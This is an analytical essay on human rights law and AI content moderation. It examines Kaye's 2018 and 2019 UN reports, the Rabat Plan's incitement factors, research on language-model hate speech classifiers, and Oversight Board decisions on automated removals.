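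### When a feed might interfere with an opinion

The right to hold opinions is absolute, so a State could never justify content ranking that interferes with it. The definition of interference therefore matters a great deal, because a loose one would cover newspapers and advertising as well as ranked feeds. Kaye recognises this difficulty in paragraph 24, where he points out that editors have always put some stories on the front page to influence readers.

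Kaye relies on a standard commentary on the Covenant to argue that the right to hold an opinion includes the right to form one by reasoning. He says that forced neurological treatment, re-education camps and threats of violence plainly violate this right, and adds in paragraph 23 that some inducements can violate it too.

Kaye relies for this last step on the UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). Kang had distributed pamphlets against South Korea's military government in the 1980s. In 1986 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment as a spy, based on confessions that he said his interrogators had obtained by torture. The prison classified him as a communist under an "ideology conversion system", which offered inmates better treatment and a greater chance of parole if they changed their political opinions. Kang, who denied being a communist, refused to "convert".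 He spent 13 years in solitary confinement and left prison in 1999 under an amnesty.

The UN Human Rights Committee found the system coercive. It held that South Korea had violated Article 19(1) and the parallel guarantee of freedom of thought in Article 18, in each case "in conjunction with" Article 26, which prohibits discrimination. It also remarked that South Korea had failed to justify the system as necessary for any permitted purpose. This remark is odd because the right permits no restriction, and it makes the Committee's reasoning somewhat unclear.

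Kaye derives a general rule from the decision that people must be free from "undue coercion" in developing their beliefs, and that an inducement may be persuasive enough to interfere with this freedom. The Committee's finding was narrower. It concerned a State that held a man in a cell, wanted him to abandon a particular opinion and made his living conditions depend on whether he did. The violation also involved discrimination.

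In paragraph 25, Kaye argues that because a handful of companies handle the vast majority of search queries, users can hardly avoid having an algorithm rank their results, and they may take the ranking for an objective account of the subject. In this argument, market power limits users' ability to escape influence, though less completely than prison limited Kang's. But a search engine does not reward anyone for changing sides, and its owner may not care what users believe as long as they keep searching.

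If a state telephone company gave free data to customers who publicly renounced an opposition party, the case would be close to Kang's. If a search company secretly moved the party's website to the tenth page of results, many people would object just as strongly, but they would be objecting to hidden manipulation, since nobody would have been offered anything or threatened. Kaye had no decided case on that kind of manipulation.

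Kaye acknowledges in paragraph 26 that the subject provides "more questions than answers", partly because there is little case law on the right to hold opinions. He calls for research and asks companies to explain how they choose their ranking criteria and check them for bias. In paragraph 58 he says that AI must not "invisibly supplant, manipulate or interfere with" people's ability to form opinions, but he gives no test for telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Irene Khan and her regional counterparts went further in a 2025 joint declaration, published by the OSCE, a European security organisation, which treats AI that undermines human autonomy as an intrusion on the absolute right to hold opinions.

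### Why automated moderation removes too much

Content removal is easier to fit into Article 19, since it plainly affects expression. In paragraph 29 Kaye argues that algorithms cannot assess cultural context, detect irony or do the critical analysis needed to identify hate speech, and are "thus more likely to default" to blocking. He limits the claim to the software available at the time.

The "thus" needs another premise, because poor understanding produces errors in both directions. A program that misses irony will delete some jokes, but it will also leave up some threats that depend on a local allusion. Kaye supplies that premise in paragraph 15, where he refers to circumstances in which a company loses little by over-moderating.

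Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving up an unlawful post costs a platform 100 in fines and bad publicity, while deleting a lawful one costs it 5 in annoyed users. If the software estimates that a post has probability *p* of being unlawful, the expected cost is 100*p* for leaving it up and 5(1 − *p*) for deleting it. Deletion is cheaper whenever *p* is above 5/105, or about 5 per cent, so the platform saves money by deleting even posts that are 95 per cent likely to be lawful. If both mistakes cost the same, it would delete only posts that were more likely unlawful than not.

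Better software would reduce the number of doubtful posts but would not change the 5 per cent threshold. Governments influence the threshold more than engineers do, because they set the fines. This supports Kaye's April objection to heavy penalties for slow removal more firmly than the weaknesses of any particular program do.

Kaye expects vulnerable groups to suffer most, because the data behind many systems contain discriminatory assumptions. He also does not regard human moderators as a reliable safeguard. In paragraph 16, he warns that people tend to defer to a machine's decision because they assume it is objective. A moderator who sees a post already marked "hate speech" may approve its removal without asking what the author meant.

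### No notice, no reasons and an automated appeal

Article 2(3) of the Covenant entitles people whose rights a State has violated to an effective remedy. In paragraph 39, Kaye summarises the law as requiring that people know about the remedy and can use it, that the investigation be prompt, thorough and impartial, and that the outcome be capable of ending a continuing violation. This duty falls on States. For companies, Kaye relies on the UN Guiding Principles, under which they should provide accessible remedies.

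Paragraph 40 explains how AI prevents this from the start. People seldom know that an algorithm has affected them. Someone may notice that their post has disappeared, but if it has dropped to the bottom of every follower's feed, they see only an unchanged page and fewer replies. People who discover the decision may still not get a reason for it, because even experts in the system may not understand its logic. Publishing the code would not necessarily help. Companies also change their algorithms constantly (Kaye cites a report of thousands of updates a year at Google), so the version that made the decision may no longer exist by the time someone complains.

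Paragraph 41 deals with companies that also use software to decide complaints. Kaye doubts that this can be an effective remedy, since it lacks discretion, attention to context and independence. The first two objections depend on how good the software is, but the objection about independence does not. If the program that failed to recognise a quotation also decides the appeal, it is likely to fail again for the same reason.

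### What the removal figures would reveal

Kaye wanted these problems handled as matters of human rights law. Companies and governments were writing ethics codes in 2018, and in paragraph 46 he suggested that their enthusiasm for these codes often implied resistance to binding regulation. He was dismayed that a British parliamentary committee had produced a 200-page report on AI that never mentioned human rights.

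His first practical demand is that users be told which decisions software makes and which ones a human checks, through notices as plain as those for security cameras. He does not think most users need source code. In paragraph 51 he asks for figures on removals, under the heading of "radical transparency". The middle column below gives imagined figures for one month on a large platform.

| Figure that Kaye requests | Invented example | What remains unknown |
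|---|---|---|
| How much content software removes | 1,000,000 posts | How many of them broke a rule |
| How often a moderator approves a removal that software suggests | 98 per cent of suggestions | Whether the software is accurate or the moderators defer to it |
| How often users contest removals | 20,000 times | Why the other 980,000 authors did not complain |
| How often their challenges succeed | 8,000 times | Whether uncontested removals contain as many mistakes |

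If its appeal decisions were right, this platform wrongly removed at least 8,000 posts, or 0.8 per cent of the total. If the contested removals were typical, it wrongly removed 400,000. The true number is probably between the two, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, while others never notice the removal or give up. Even if a company published all four figures, the public could not tell whether its error rate was below 1 per cent or close to 40 per cent.

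Outside reviewers could narrow the range by checking a random sample of removals, including those that nobody contested. Kaye does not ask for such a sample, but in paragraph 51 he asks companies to disclose the limits of their systems, including known failures and measures of confidence, and to publish trends in what they display, with case studies of why some content gets priority. Disclosing known failures would not reveal errors that nobody has found.

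### Impact assessments and audits

In paragraph 53 Kaye recommends human rights impact assessments before anyone buys, develops or uses an AI system, involving outside reviewers as well as the organisation's own staff. Paragraph 54 adds consultation with civil society and with groups that have historically had little say. A government that consults the public after signing a contract has much less freedom to reverse the decision. In paragraph 68 he applies the same idea to a company introducing an existing system in a new country, where a filter designed around American English may have to process languages and insults that its designers never considered.

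Under the report, audits should continue after an AI system is launched. Companies objected that audits would reveal their trade secrets to outsiders. In paragraph 55, Kaye accepts that this concern may be well founded, but argues that a vendor cannot rely on secrecy when a public body uses its system, because that body must account for its decisions. He then lists ways to inspect a system without publishing it.

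One option is escrow, in which a company deposits its algorithm with experts who examine it in confidence. Another is confidential access for regulators. Companies in Australia and New Zealand already submit the algorithms in gambling machines for audit. Regulators can check those machines against fixed rules about odds and payouts, but an auditor of a hate speech filter first has to decide which posts the filter should have removed. An algorithm held in escrow also soon goes out of date if the company keeps changing the original.

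Kaye's most ambitious suggestion, in paragraph 56, is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving to another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how this applies to AI. The public statement *x* might be that a model reaches a certain level of accuracy or fairness on a given set of test cases, and the secret *w* is the model. The proof shows that *x* and *w* satisfy an agreed relation, so the auditor can confirm the score without seeing the model.

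Kaye wrote only that algorithms could "conceivably" generate such proofs. Researchers have since pursued the idea, for instance in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), they had working proofs for some neural networks by April 2026, but the computation was still prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. That paper favours a method that needs less computation, in which the auditor runs the test inside a sealed part of a processor, which then certifies which model it ran and that nobody altered the results. Cheating is also a concern, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* looks for a scheme in which even a powerful adversary cannot get a model to pass without the property being tested.

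Cryptography can verify that a model achieved a score, but not that the score was worth achieving. A proof that a filter treats two dialects equally on 10,000 test posts does not cover a third dialect that the test left out, and no one has turned "necessary and proportionate" into a property that a program can verify. The value of a proof would depend mostly on the choice of test cases, so users and civil society groups would need a say in choosing them.

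Kaye asks more of companies than of States. He calls on companies to make all AI code fully auditable and to publish the results of audits (paragraph 69), but says States should contribute by "considering" laws that require auditable code and a record of what a system did (paragraph 57). As in April, he does not say what error rate should count as failing an audit.

### A person to hear the complaint

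In paragraph 60, Kaye says that companies should ensure that a person reviews requests for remedy. He also says they should tell users when an algorithm made a decision or suggested one that a person then approved, and give them information about the logic behind it. Without that information, users cannot tell the reviewer what went wrong.

Reviewing complaints is a much smaller task than reviewing every removal, even for the large platforms that in effect told readers of Kaye's report they had too much content for people to check. Suppose a platform restricts a million items a day and users contest 2 per cent of them. At ten minutes each, the 20,000 complaints would occupy about 420 reviewers working eight-hour days, while checking all million removals with the same care would take nearly 21,000. A very large company could easily afford 420 reviewers, but a small platform with the same rate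 of complaints might struggle to cover every language its users speak.

Human review restores discretion and, if the reviewer is competent, attention to context. But the reviewer is usually not independent, because they work for the company that made the mistake. Kaye's August report does not solve this problem, though the industry-wide social media council he proposed in April would have partly solved it.

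### Caution about a general AI law

In paragraph 42 Kaye noted that no State had yet proposed a comprehensive law on AI. He cautioned that the field was changing quickly and that a general law might make up for its lack of detail with rules that were too strict or too lax. He thought laws for particular sectors might be preferable, and that existing law, such as data protection, might be enough for some problems. The European Union later adopted a comprehensive AI Act, in 2024. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) compares laws and policies on AI-generated content in Brazil, China, the EU, India, South Korea and the United States.

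Despite his caution, Kaye supports some regulation. In paragraph 63 he supports rules that require businesses to carry out impact assessments and audits, but says States should ensure that any AI regulation that interferes with freedom of expression is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate objective under Article 19(3). In paragraph 64 he suggests that States may need to regulate technology monopolies.

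### Chatbots and autocomplete

That condition would protect a chatbot's answers only if interfering with them counts as interfering with freedom of expression, a question Kaye never asks. He mentions chatbots in paragraph 4 as an example of narrow AI, and notes in paragraph 11 that search engines complete or predict users' queries. He comes closest to judging words produced by software in paragraph 37, where he says that autocomplete functions have given racially discriminatory results. He discusses these results under the duty not to discriminate, as harm that a product does to people, and does not consider whether anyone has a right to read them.

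*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* notes that legal scholars have discussed AI and free expression for more than a decade, and cites work from 2012 and 2013, years before Kaye's report. Much of that literature concerned search engines and recommendation systems, the technologies Kaye focused on. The paper also distinguishes the parties whose rights might be at stake, which helps readers judge what they can fairly infer from his report.

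Kaye treats an AI system as a tool whose objectives people define, and nothing he writes suggests that it could hold rights under the Covenant.

A developer could find more support in the report. If people choose the data and the objectives, a company might argue that the output is its own speech, much as a front page is a newspaper's. Kaye's comparison between feeds and front pages would help that argument, but it concerns their influence on readers rather than who is speaking. Throughout the report, he gives companies responsibilities and does not discuss whether they have speech rights in what their software produces. Paragraph 8 also weakens the developer's case, since an answer that nobody at the company foresaw is difficult to call the company's message.

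The best inference from the report concerns users. Paragraph 27 affirms the right to seek and receive "information and ideas of all kinds", and paragraph 38 says that a search engine's reliance on biased software to categorise images can interfere with people's rights to seek, receive and impart information. Kaye thus accepts that a machine's output can affect whether people find what they are looking for. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that people's right to seek and receive information covers generated output, and that their right to impart it applies when they share that output as part of their own speech. The search engines Kaye discussed mostly led people to material made by other people, whereas a chatbot's answer may have no human author. Applying his reasoning to chatbots therefore requires accepting that "information" in Article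 19(2) need not come from a person. Kaye did not take that step, but it is reasonable because the provision does not say that information must have a human source.

But a government could cite paragraph 67 of the same report, read on its own, to support an order requiring a chatbot to withhold offensive answers. The paragraph says that companies "must prevent and account for discrimination" in what their systems produce as well as in the data they use. Such an order would block the dialogue a novelist might request for a bigoted character, and Kaye does not weigh the duty to prevent discrimination against the novelist's right to receive that dialogue.

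## Kaye's 2019 report on online hate speech and the Rabat test

In August 2018 Kaye wrote that software could not do the critical analysis needed to identify hate speech. He explained what that analysis involves in his October 2019 report to the UN General Assembly on online hate speech (A/74/486). Kaye notes that international treaties do not define "hate speech", and that many governments exploit the vague phrase to attack dissenters and non-believers. The phrase also sounds mild ("it's just speech"), which seems to discourage governments and companies from acting against real incitement. He therefore starts from Article 20(2), which covers a narrower category, and from the six factors of the Rabat Plan of Action.

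### A duty to prohibit, within limits

Article 19(3) lets States restrict expression in narrow circumstances, while Article 20(2) obliges them to prohibit advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement. Kaye follows General Comment 34, in which the Human Rights Committee requires States to justify even the prohibitions that the Covenant demands "in strict conformity with article 19". A State must have a law against incitement, but the law and each use of it must pass the three-part test.

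Suppose a State makes "stirring up ethnic hatred" a crime without defining it, and jails a man for ten years over one post urging shopkeepers not to serve a minority. The post may well be incitement to discrimination, and the State has met its duty to legislate. But the offence is too vague to meet the requirement of legality, and the sentence is very probably disproportionate. The State did not have to use criminal law, because Article 20(2) requires only a prohibition "by law", which civil law can provide.

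Kaye cites section 130 of the German Criminal Code as an example of a vague law. It punishes people who incite hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace. He objects that the section does not define "incite" or "hatred", although Germany fines platforms that fail to remove posts violating it. This objection is hasty, because the Rabat experts accepted definitions that come from "authoritative interpretation" as well as from the text of a law, and Kaye's own footnote cites a 2008 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

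Much hateful speech does not incite anyone. Article 20(2) does not require a State to prohibit such speech, and the State may restrict it only if the restriction passes the three-part test. In Kaye's view, blasphemy laws fail this test because Article 19 protects people, not beliefs. A State may restrict abuse aimed at an identifiable victim to protect that person's rights, even if the abuser is not trying to incite others. A statement of prejudice alone will often not be severe enough to justify restriction, but Kaye wants governments to condemn it and counter it through education.

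The 1965 convention on racial discrimination is harder to fit into this scheme. Its Article 4 requires States to punish incitement to racial discrimination, but also "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", whether or not it incites anyone. Kaye relies on the convention's monitoring committee, which in 2013 advised States to reserve criminal law for serious cases and to apply the conditions of Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He calls this a sign of "converging interpretations". The convergence comes from the committees that interpret the two treaties, whose wording is still quite different.

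Kaye also argues that the prohibition of incitement should cover groups not mentioned in Article 20(2), such as women, disabled people and gay people, because human rights law now protects them from discrimination. His concern is reasonable, but the drafters listed only national, racial and religious hatred. A State can already outlaw incitement against gay people under Article 19(3) to protect the rights of others. Kaye's reading would require States to do this, but he cites no decision that imposes such a duty.

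### The Rabat Plan of Action

OHCHR held workshops on incitement in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011, and a final meeting in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012. About 45 experts took part in the series, including Frank La Rue, then Special Rapporteur, and governments could attend as observers. The experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action on 5 October, and its English text is an appendix to the United Nations' *Informe anual de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013). The plan is therefore an expert recommendation that did not need government approval.

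The experts thought States were failing to prosecute real incitement while also using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. A high threshold for incitement helps prevent this persecution but does little to make a reluctant prosecutor act.

The United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action defines hatred and hostility as "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards a group. Advocacy requires an intention to promote such hatred publicly, and incitement means statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. The experts took these definitions from ARTICLE 19's Camden Principles, which they acknowledged are a "progressive interpretation" of the law. Kaye quotes the definitions as the plan's own and urges States to adopt them.

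For deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime, the experts proposed six factors:

1. Context: the social and political situation in which someone made and spread the statement.
2. Speaker: the person's position in society, and in particular their standing with the audience.
3. Intent: negligence and recklessness are not enough, because "advocacy" and "incitement" mean more than passing material on. There must be a triangle of speaker, audience and target group.
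4. Content and form: how provocative and direct the words are, their style, and the kind of argument they make.
5. Extent: how public the statement was, how often and how widely it circulated, and whether the audience had the means to act on it.
6. Likelihood, including imminence: nobody has to have acted, but a court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group.

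It is not entirely clear how the six factors combine. UN guidance for field staff, which the Carter Center quotes, treats an expression as criminal only if it fulfils all six. Under the plan's own wording, intent and some risk of harm are necessary, but a court merely "should" consider the speaker's standing. This looser reading makes better sense, because an unknown person can start a riot in a tense enough town. The choice also matters to programmers. If speech must fulfil all six factors, a program can check them in turn and stop at the first one that isn't met. If a court weighs them, programmers need to know how much influence a speaker needs to make up for a small audience, and the experts gave no figures for that.

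### What Kaye asks of companies

Kaye wants companies to use the Rabat factors too, although "they need not be applied in the same way" as in a criminal trial. He bases this recommendation on the UN Guiding Principles. The objections to his 2018 proposal also apply to this one.

Kaye asks companies to tie their definitions of hate speech to human rights law, and finds most existing definitions hard to understand. The Chinese messaging app WeChat banned anything hateful, profane "or otherwise objectionable". YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had much more detailed rules, but did not explain what they meant by promoting hatred or targeting a group. Kaye says a policy should state whom it protects, what harm it aims to prevent, which content it bans and whether anyone is exempt. It should protect journalists who quote hate speech to report on it. Politicians should follow the same rules as other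 users by default. A company that makes an exception for political speech should consider that incitement by a leader is almost certainly more harmful than incitement by other users.

Kaye accepts that a company may restrict speech that a State could not, provided it explains the difference in advance. For example, a platform might ban a racial slur, even though human rights law would not allow a State to ban it merely because someone used it.

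He also asks companies to consider milder measures before deletion. Besides the warnings and limits on reach described in his 2018 report, they can block a post in one country, hold it back temporarily while staff review it, or leave it up and give its targets better tools for blocking the author. Kaye adopts three steps from Aswad, under which a company first looks for a tool that does not interfere with the speech, otherwise chooses the one that interferes least, and then shows that it works. If an affected user or any member of the public asks, the company should have to demonstrate publicly that its choice was necessary and proportionate. He does not say which measure suits which degree of severity, though a warning label that may be enough for a slur in an argument about football would be useless on a call to burn down a mosque that evening.

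In 2018, Kaye wanted a person to review complaints. In 2019 he went further, calling for human involvement whenever a company uses automation to enforce its hate speech rules. He also wanted an evaluation of context that includes the communities most affected. He said reviewers should know the coded language people use to hide incitement, and should consider the speaker's intent, the audience and the local situation. He wrote that none of this was possible "with artificial intelligence alone".

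That verdict was fair in 2019 but is now too sweeping. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German competition for detecting harmful posts, reports that large language models have shown strong abilities in handling the meaning of hateful language, though current systems only partly meet the thresholds in criminal law. A model may well recognise a coded insult that a tired moderator would miss. But unless the platform supplies the information, it cannot tell whether the author leads a political party or has few followers, or whether the group in question was recently attacked.

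### Upload filters for hate speech

Kaye opposed compulsory filters in general in his April 2018 report, and in his 2019 report he called the push for filters against hate speech "ill-advised". He argued that filters block posts before publication without due process, so users have to argue for their right to speak when the State should have to justify the restriction. He wrote that filters were "notoriously unable" to deal with the ordinary language in which people express hatred, and he cited research suggesting that they disproportionately harm historically underrepresented communities. He also argued that compulsory filters give companies more power over lawful speech, with little oversight.

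Better software weakens the complaint about language and might reduce the harm to minorities, but it does not address due process or oversight. The Rabat factors suggest that even a filter that interpreted language perfectly would have difficulty judging a post's extent, because the post has no readers at the moment of upload. The filter has to predict how far the post will spread and who will see it, while a moderator who looks at it an hour later can check who has seen it so far.

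Instead of filters, Kaye repeats his 2018 demand for orders from independent courts and adds a right of appeal. He also wants States to require companies to publish how they enforce their rules. Courts are too slow to respond during a riot, so he says companies should be ready to react quickly under their own policies when tension rises. Companies would therefore still make the most urgent decisions without a judge.

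### A leader's post and a chatbot's answer

Neither Kaye nor the Rabat experts applied the six factors to AI-generated output. The following comparison extends them to an invented case, so neither text can be cited as authority for it.

Suppose that three weeks before an election, arsonists burn two houses belonging to a minority called the Varen. The leader of the governing party then posts to two million followers: "The Varen poisoned our wells. Drive them out before we vote. You know which houses are theirs." In the same week, a chatbot produces the same words for one user in the same district.

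| Factor | The leader's post | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Recent arson and an election make violence more likely | The same, because the user lives in the same place |
| Speaker | A leader whom the audience trusts | No speaker with a position in society; the question moves to the user or the company |
| Intent | The leader's public demand to supporters is strong evidence | The question moves to what the user wanted, or what the company meant the system to do |
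| Content and form | An accusation, a demand and a hint about addresses | Identical |
| Extent | Public, with two million followers | One reader, in private |
| Likelihood | High, since people have already attacked Varen houses | Depends mostly on what the user does next |

The leader's post is serious under every factor, and a court very probably could treat it as incitement. The court would still have to check that the law defined the offence and that the penalty was proportionate. The platform could remove the post at once.

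The context and content factors apply to a chatbot as before. Extent and likelihood also apply, but they usually support the opposite conclusion. Speaker and intent do not obviously apply to the chatbot itself, because it holds no office and criminal law does not treat it as having intentions. Whose standing and intent matter depends on how the words came about.

If the user is a novelist who asked for a villain's speech, she has no intention of promoting hatred, so the text falls well short of the threshold. If the user is a party organiser who asked for a message to send to supporters, his request is good evidence of intent. But until he sends the message he is its only reader, so the triangle of speaker, audience and target is incomplete. Once he sends it, he becomes the speaker, and a court can apply all six factors to him as if he had written it himself.

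The case is harder if a resident asked only whether the well water was safe. She had no intent to incite hatred and is the audience, so only the company could be treated as the speaker. Unless it built the chatbot to spread hatred, it was at most reckless, which the Rabat experts held was not enough. The chatbot's answer could therefore frighten her into supporting an expulsion without anyone having committed incitement under Article 20(2).

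The company would still have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles, including human rights due diligence. The extent factor is useful here when applied to the whole system. If the chatbot gives the same answer to 50,000 residents of the district in a week, the result is close to a broadcast, even though each conversation is private and only the company can see the total.

The UN refugee agency (UNHCR)'s guidance for staff, *Hate speech severity assessment*, supports focusing on the people who use software rather than on the software itself. Its questions about intent include whether a speaker used automated software with fake profiles and trolls. It treats the automation as evidence of what the speaker was trying to do, and of the scale and sophistication of the effort.

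### Turning the factors into instructions

The Rabat factors are fairly easy to turn into a questionnaire for people. UNHCR supplies a set of questions for each factor, but warns that the assessor needs a deep understanding of the local language, culture and politics. It notes that UN investigators in Myanmar found some hate speech against the Rohingya hard to identify because it used fables and allegories. In a toolkit on the Council of Europe's website, analysts give answers that a computer could easily store. They rate past violence against the target's group on a scale of severity, and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the target belongs to a vulnerable group. If someone attacks a Roma business owner, the answer is "yes" if the attack is on him as a Roma and "no" if it is on him as a big businessman.

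Researchers have so far used language models to automate parts of this analysis, or to apply national laws that resemble it, but not to assess all six factors together. Content gets the most attention. *xList-Hate* (2026) divides the judgement into ten questions, such as whether a post dehumanises a group, incites action against it, or quotes a slur only to explain it. That last distinction would protect the journalists Kaye was worried about. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) concerns generated output and names Article 20(2) as a related theory. One of its templates checks for a call to action, a type of harm and a target group. Its list of groups includes gender, disability and caste, so it is closer to Kaye's broad reading of Article 20(2) than to the treaty's wording.

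Intent is harder to automate because a court would look for it in the speaker's other statements and conduct, whereas a model given only the post has to infer it from the wording. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tests fixed rules that combine a model's answers to separate questions. Under one rule, a post is hate speech if the model classifies it as intentional and as expressing, for example, animosity towards people in a protected group. Animosity is far below the Rabat threshold. Splitting a decision into clear questions makes it easier to inspect, but the resulting rule can still be one that no State could lawfully enforce.

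The most encouraging results concern the German law that Kaye criticised. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) turns Section 130(1) into a tree of yes-or-no questions. A lawyer writes the tree, a language model answers each question with the help of selected legal materials, and ordinary logic combines the answers. To be an offence under the provision, a post must incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures, be aimed at a protected group or its members, and be suited to disturbing the public peace.

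One post in the dataset calls ethnic Germans subhuman "potatoes" who deserve to be wiped out. It calls for violence, and German law protects the majority population as well as minorities. But von Cossel adopts a reading of the law under which the post is not suited to disturbing the public peace, because the majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. A model asked only whether the post is illegal may label it illegal because it is offensive, an error he calls "scope drift".

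The tree reduced that error considerably. Without it, the models' precision was 0.34 to 0.49, so more than half of the posts they flagged were lawful. With it, precision rose to between 0.80 and 0.86, and the models still caught 82 to 89 per cent of the illegal posts. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group as well as a Max Planck institute, so he has an interest in the method's success, but the difference is too large to dismiss. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* also found that concrete legal knowledge and worked examples help, in its case with German defamation offences.

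These results do not come from an automated Rabat test. The German decision tree has no separate branch for the speaker's standing, intent or the size of the audience. Its public-peace question partly overlaps with the Rabat factors of context and likelihood, but it is about whether a post is suited to disturbing the peace rather than whether action against the group is reasonably probable.

Precision in a test also depends on how common illegal posts are in the sample. Suppose a classifier catches 85 per cent of illegal posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful ones. If a quarter of the posts in a test are illegal, its precision is 85 per cent. On a platform where one post in a thousand is illegal, it would catch 85 illegal posts in every 100,000 posts and wrongly flag about 5,000 lawful ones, so its precision would be under 2 per cent. Most everyday posts are easier to recognise as lawful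 than those in a hate speech dataset, so the actual drop in precision would probably be smaller. But *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which tested detectors on a representative sample of tweets, reports low scores for some languages. The best conventional detector for French had an average precision of 0.31, where a perfect ranking of hateful above harmless tweets would score 1.

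Different models also reach different verdicts on the same content, as Fasching and Lelkes (2025) found when they compared seven leading systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. A user who has read the rules may then be unable to predict the result, which the legality condition is meant to prevent. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, explain the problem using legal theory's distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which leaves the decision to whoever applies it. They argue that Facebook's written hate speech policy gradually became more like a set of rules, but that language models enforce it more like a standard, through vast numbers of small distinctions that nobody wrote down.

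The Rabat test is a standard, so flexible enforcement is not necessarily a fault. But a judge who weighs the six factors has evidence about each of them and gives reasons that a higher court can review. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) comes closer to a judge's task by instructing a model to examine matters such as the speaker's role, the audience and the likely impact under the free-expression article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The study uses cases from the European Court, whose judgments set out such facts. A platform would have to gather them for every post, which would require a good deal of information about its users' positions, audiences and surroundings.

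UNHCR's *Monitoring hate speech with data-driven alert system* describes a platform, developed with OHCHR and others, that uses language software and human review to find hatred against refugees on social media. UNHCR piloted it during the Rohingya crisis and the displacement of Venezuelans and Haitians in the Americas. The system alerts staff and partners but does not remove posts.

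## Automated removals judged by the test: Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike UNHCR's alert system, which leaves the decision about a post to people, Meta's software deletes posts by itself. Since January 2021, the company's Oversight Board has judged some of those deletions against Article 19. Facebook, now Meta, created the Board to hear users who have exhausted the company's own appeals. A panel of five members prepares each decision, and a majority of the Board must approve it. Meta has agreed to obey the Board's ruling on the post and to consider applying it to identical posts in a similar context. It must answer the Board's wider recommendations but may reject them. The Board bases its use of the Covenant on the UN Guiding Principles, which Meta adopted in its 2021 human rights policy, and uses the three-part test to work out what those principles require of the company.

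### A nudity filter and a cancer campaign

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post, although Facebook's rules expressly allowed nipples in this context. The user appealed to the company and then to the Board. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. It also wanted the Board to judge the outcome regardless of whether software or a person had produced it.

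The Board went ahead. If Facebook could end a case by correcting its mistake, it could keep embarrassing cases away from the Board. In the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, published in January 2021, the three-part analysis runs as follows:

- Legality: failed. Instagram's own guidelines mentioned breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but not cancer awareness. Users could not tell that Facebook's more generous rules took precedence, and the removal notice cited only the Instagram guidelines.
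- Legitimate aim: passed. Facebook said the nudity rule helped to keep out images of child abuse and intimate pictures shared without consent, which the Board accepted as protecting the rights of others.
- Necessity and proportionality: failed. The Board held that removing information of public interest "without cause cannot be proportionate", and that automation without safeguards is not a proportionate way to police adult nudity.

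The second finding is generous because the Board let the company justify a broad ban on nudity with the aims of two much narrower rules. The Board itself noted that those separate rules already covered both kinds of abusive image. It thus avoided the difficulty Douek had raised, that platforms remove a great deal of nudity for reasons not listed in Article 19(3).

The Board also found that the errors would mostly affect women, because the rule treats female nipples differently from male ones. Restoring the post in December could not make up for its absence during the October campaign.

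The Board drew much of its reasoning about software from Kaye's work. It cited his August 2018 report for the limits of automation in understanding context and for the principle that users should be able to appeal to a person. It cited his April 2018 report for companies' responsibility to provide a remedy, and a 2020 report by the rapporteur for the importance of health information. The Board also recommended a continuing internal audit of a statistically representative sample of automated removals, which Kaye had not asked for.

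The decision contains no appeal statistics. Facebook had said publicly that it could not always offer appeals during the pandemic, and the Board could not establish that a person had reviewed this appeal.

The Board thought the filter had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in the image. Meta disputed part of this explanation. It said that people who post pornography add such words to get past the filter, so it could not exempt every image containing them. It also said that genuine awareness posts were rare compared with posts that broke the nudity rule, which left the filter few examples to learn from. If that is right, the filter will tend to be least reliable for legitimate speech that few people post.

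Meta added breast cancer awareness to the exceptions in Instagram's guidelines and, in July 2021, introduced better detection of text about it. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, in one 30-day period in 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the software would previously have removed. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, but a person could now check them. Meta promised only to test the effect of telling users when software had made a decision. The problem persisted, and the Oversight Board later had to deal with a post about breast self-examination.

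### One reviewer's mistake, copied by a machine

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a man on the ground, with the motto "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Only three people had viewed it when Facebook's software removed it sixteen months later.

The software had matched the cartoon to a "media matching" bank, which stores digital fingerprints of content that reviewers have judged to break the rules. This bank was for criminal organisations, and a reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before anything entered the bank. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal on a different ground, incitement to violence. It restored the cartoon about a month after removing it, once the Board had taken the case, and admitted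 that both decisions were wrong.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how an accurate matching tool, a technology Kaye had been fairly relaxed about in 2018, can spread one person's error across a platform. Users appealed against 215 removals of the same cartoon and won 210 times. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the matching bank.

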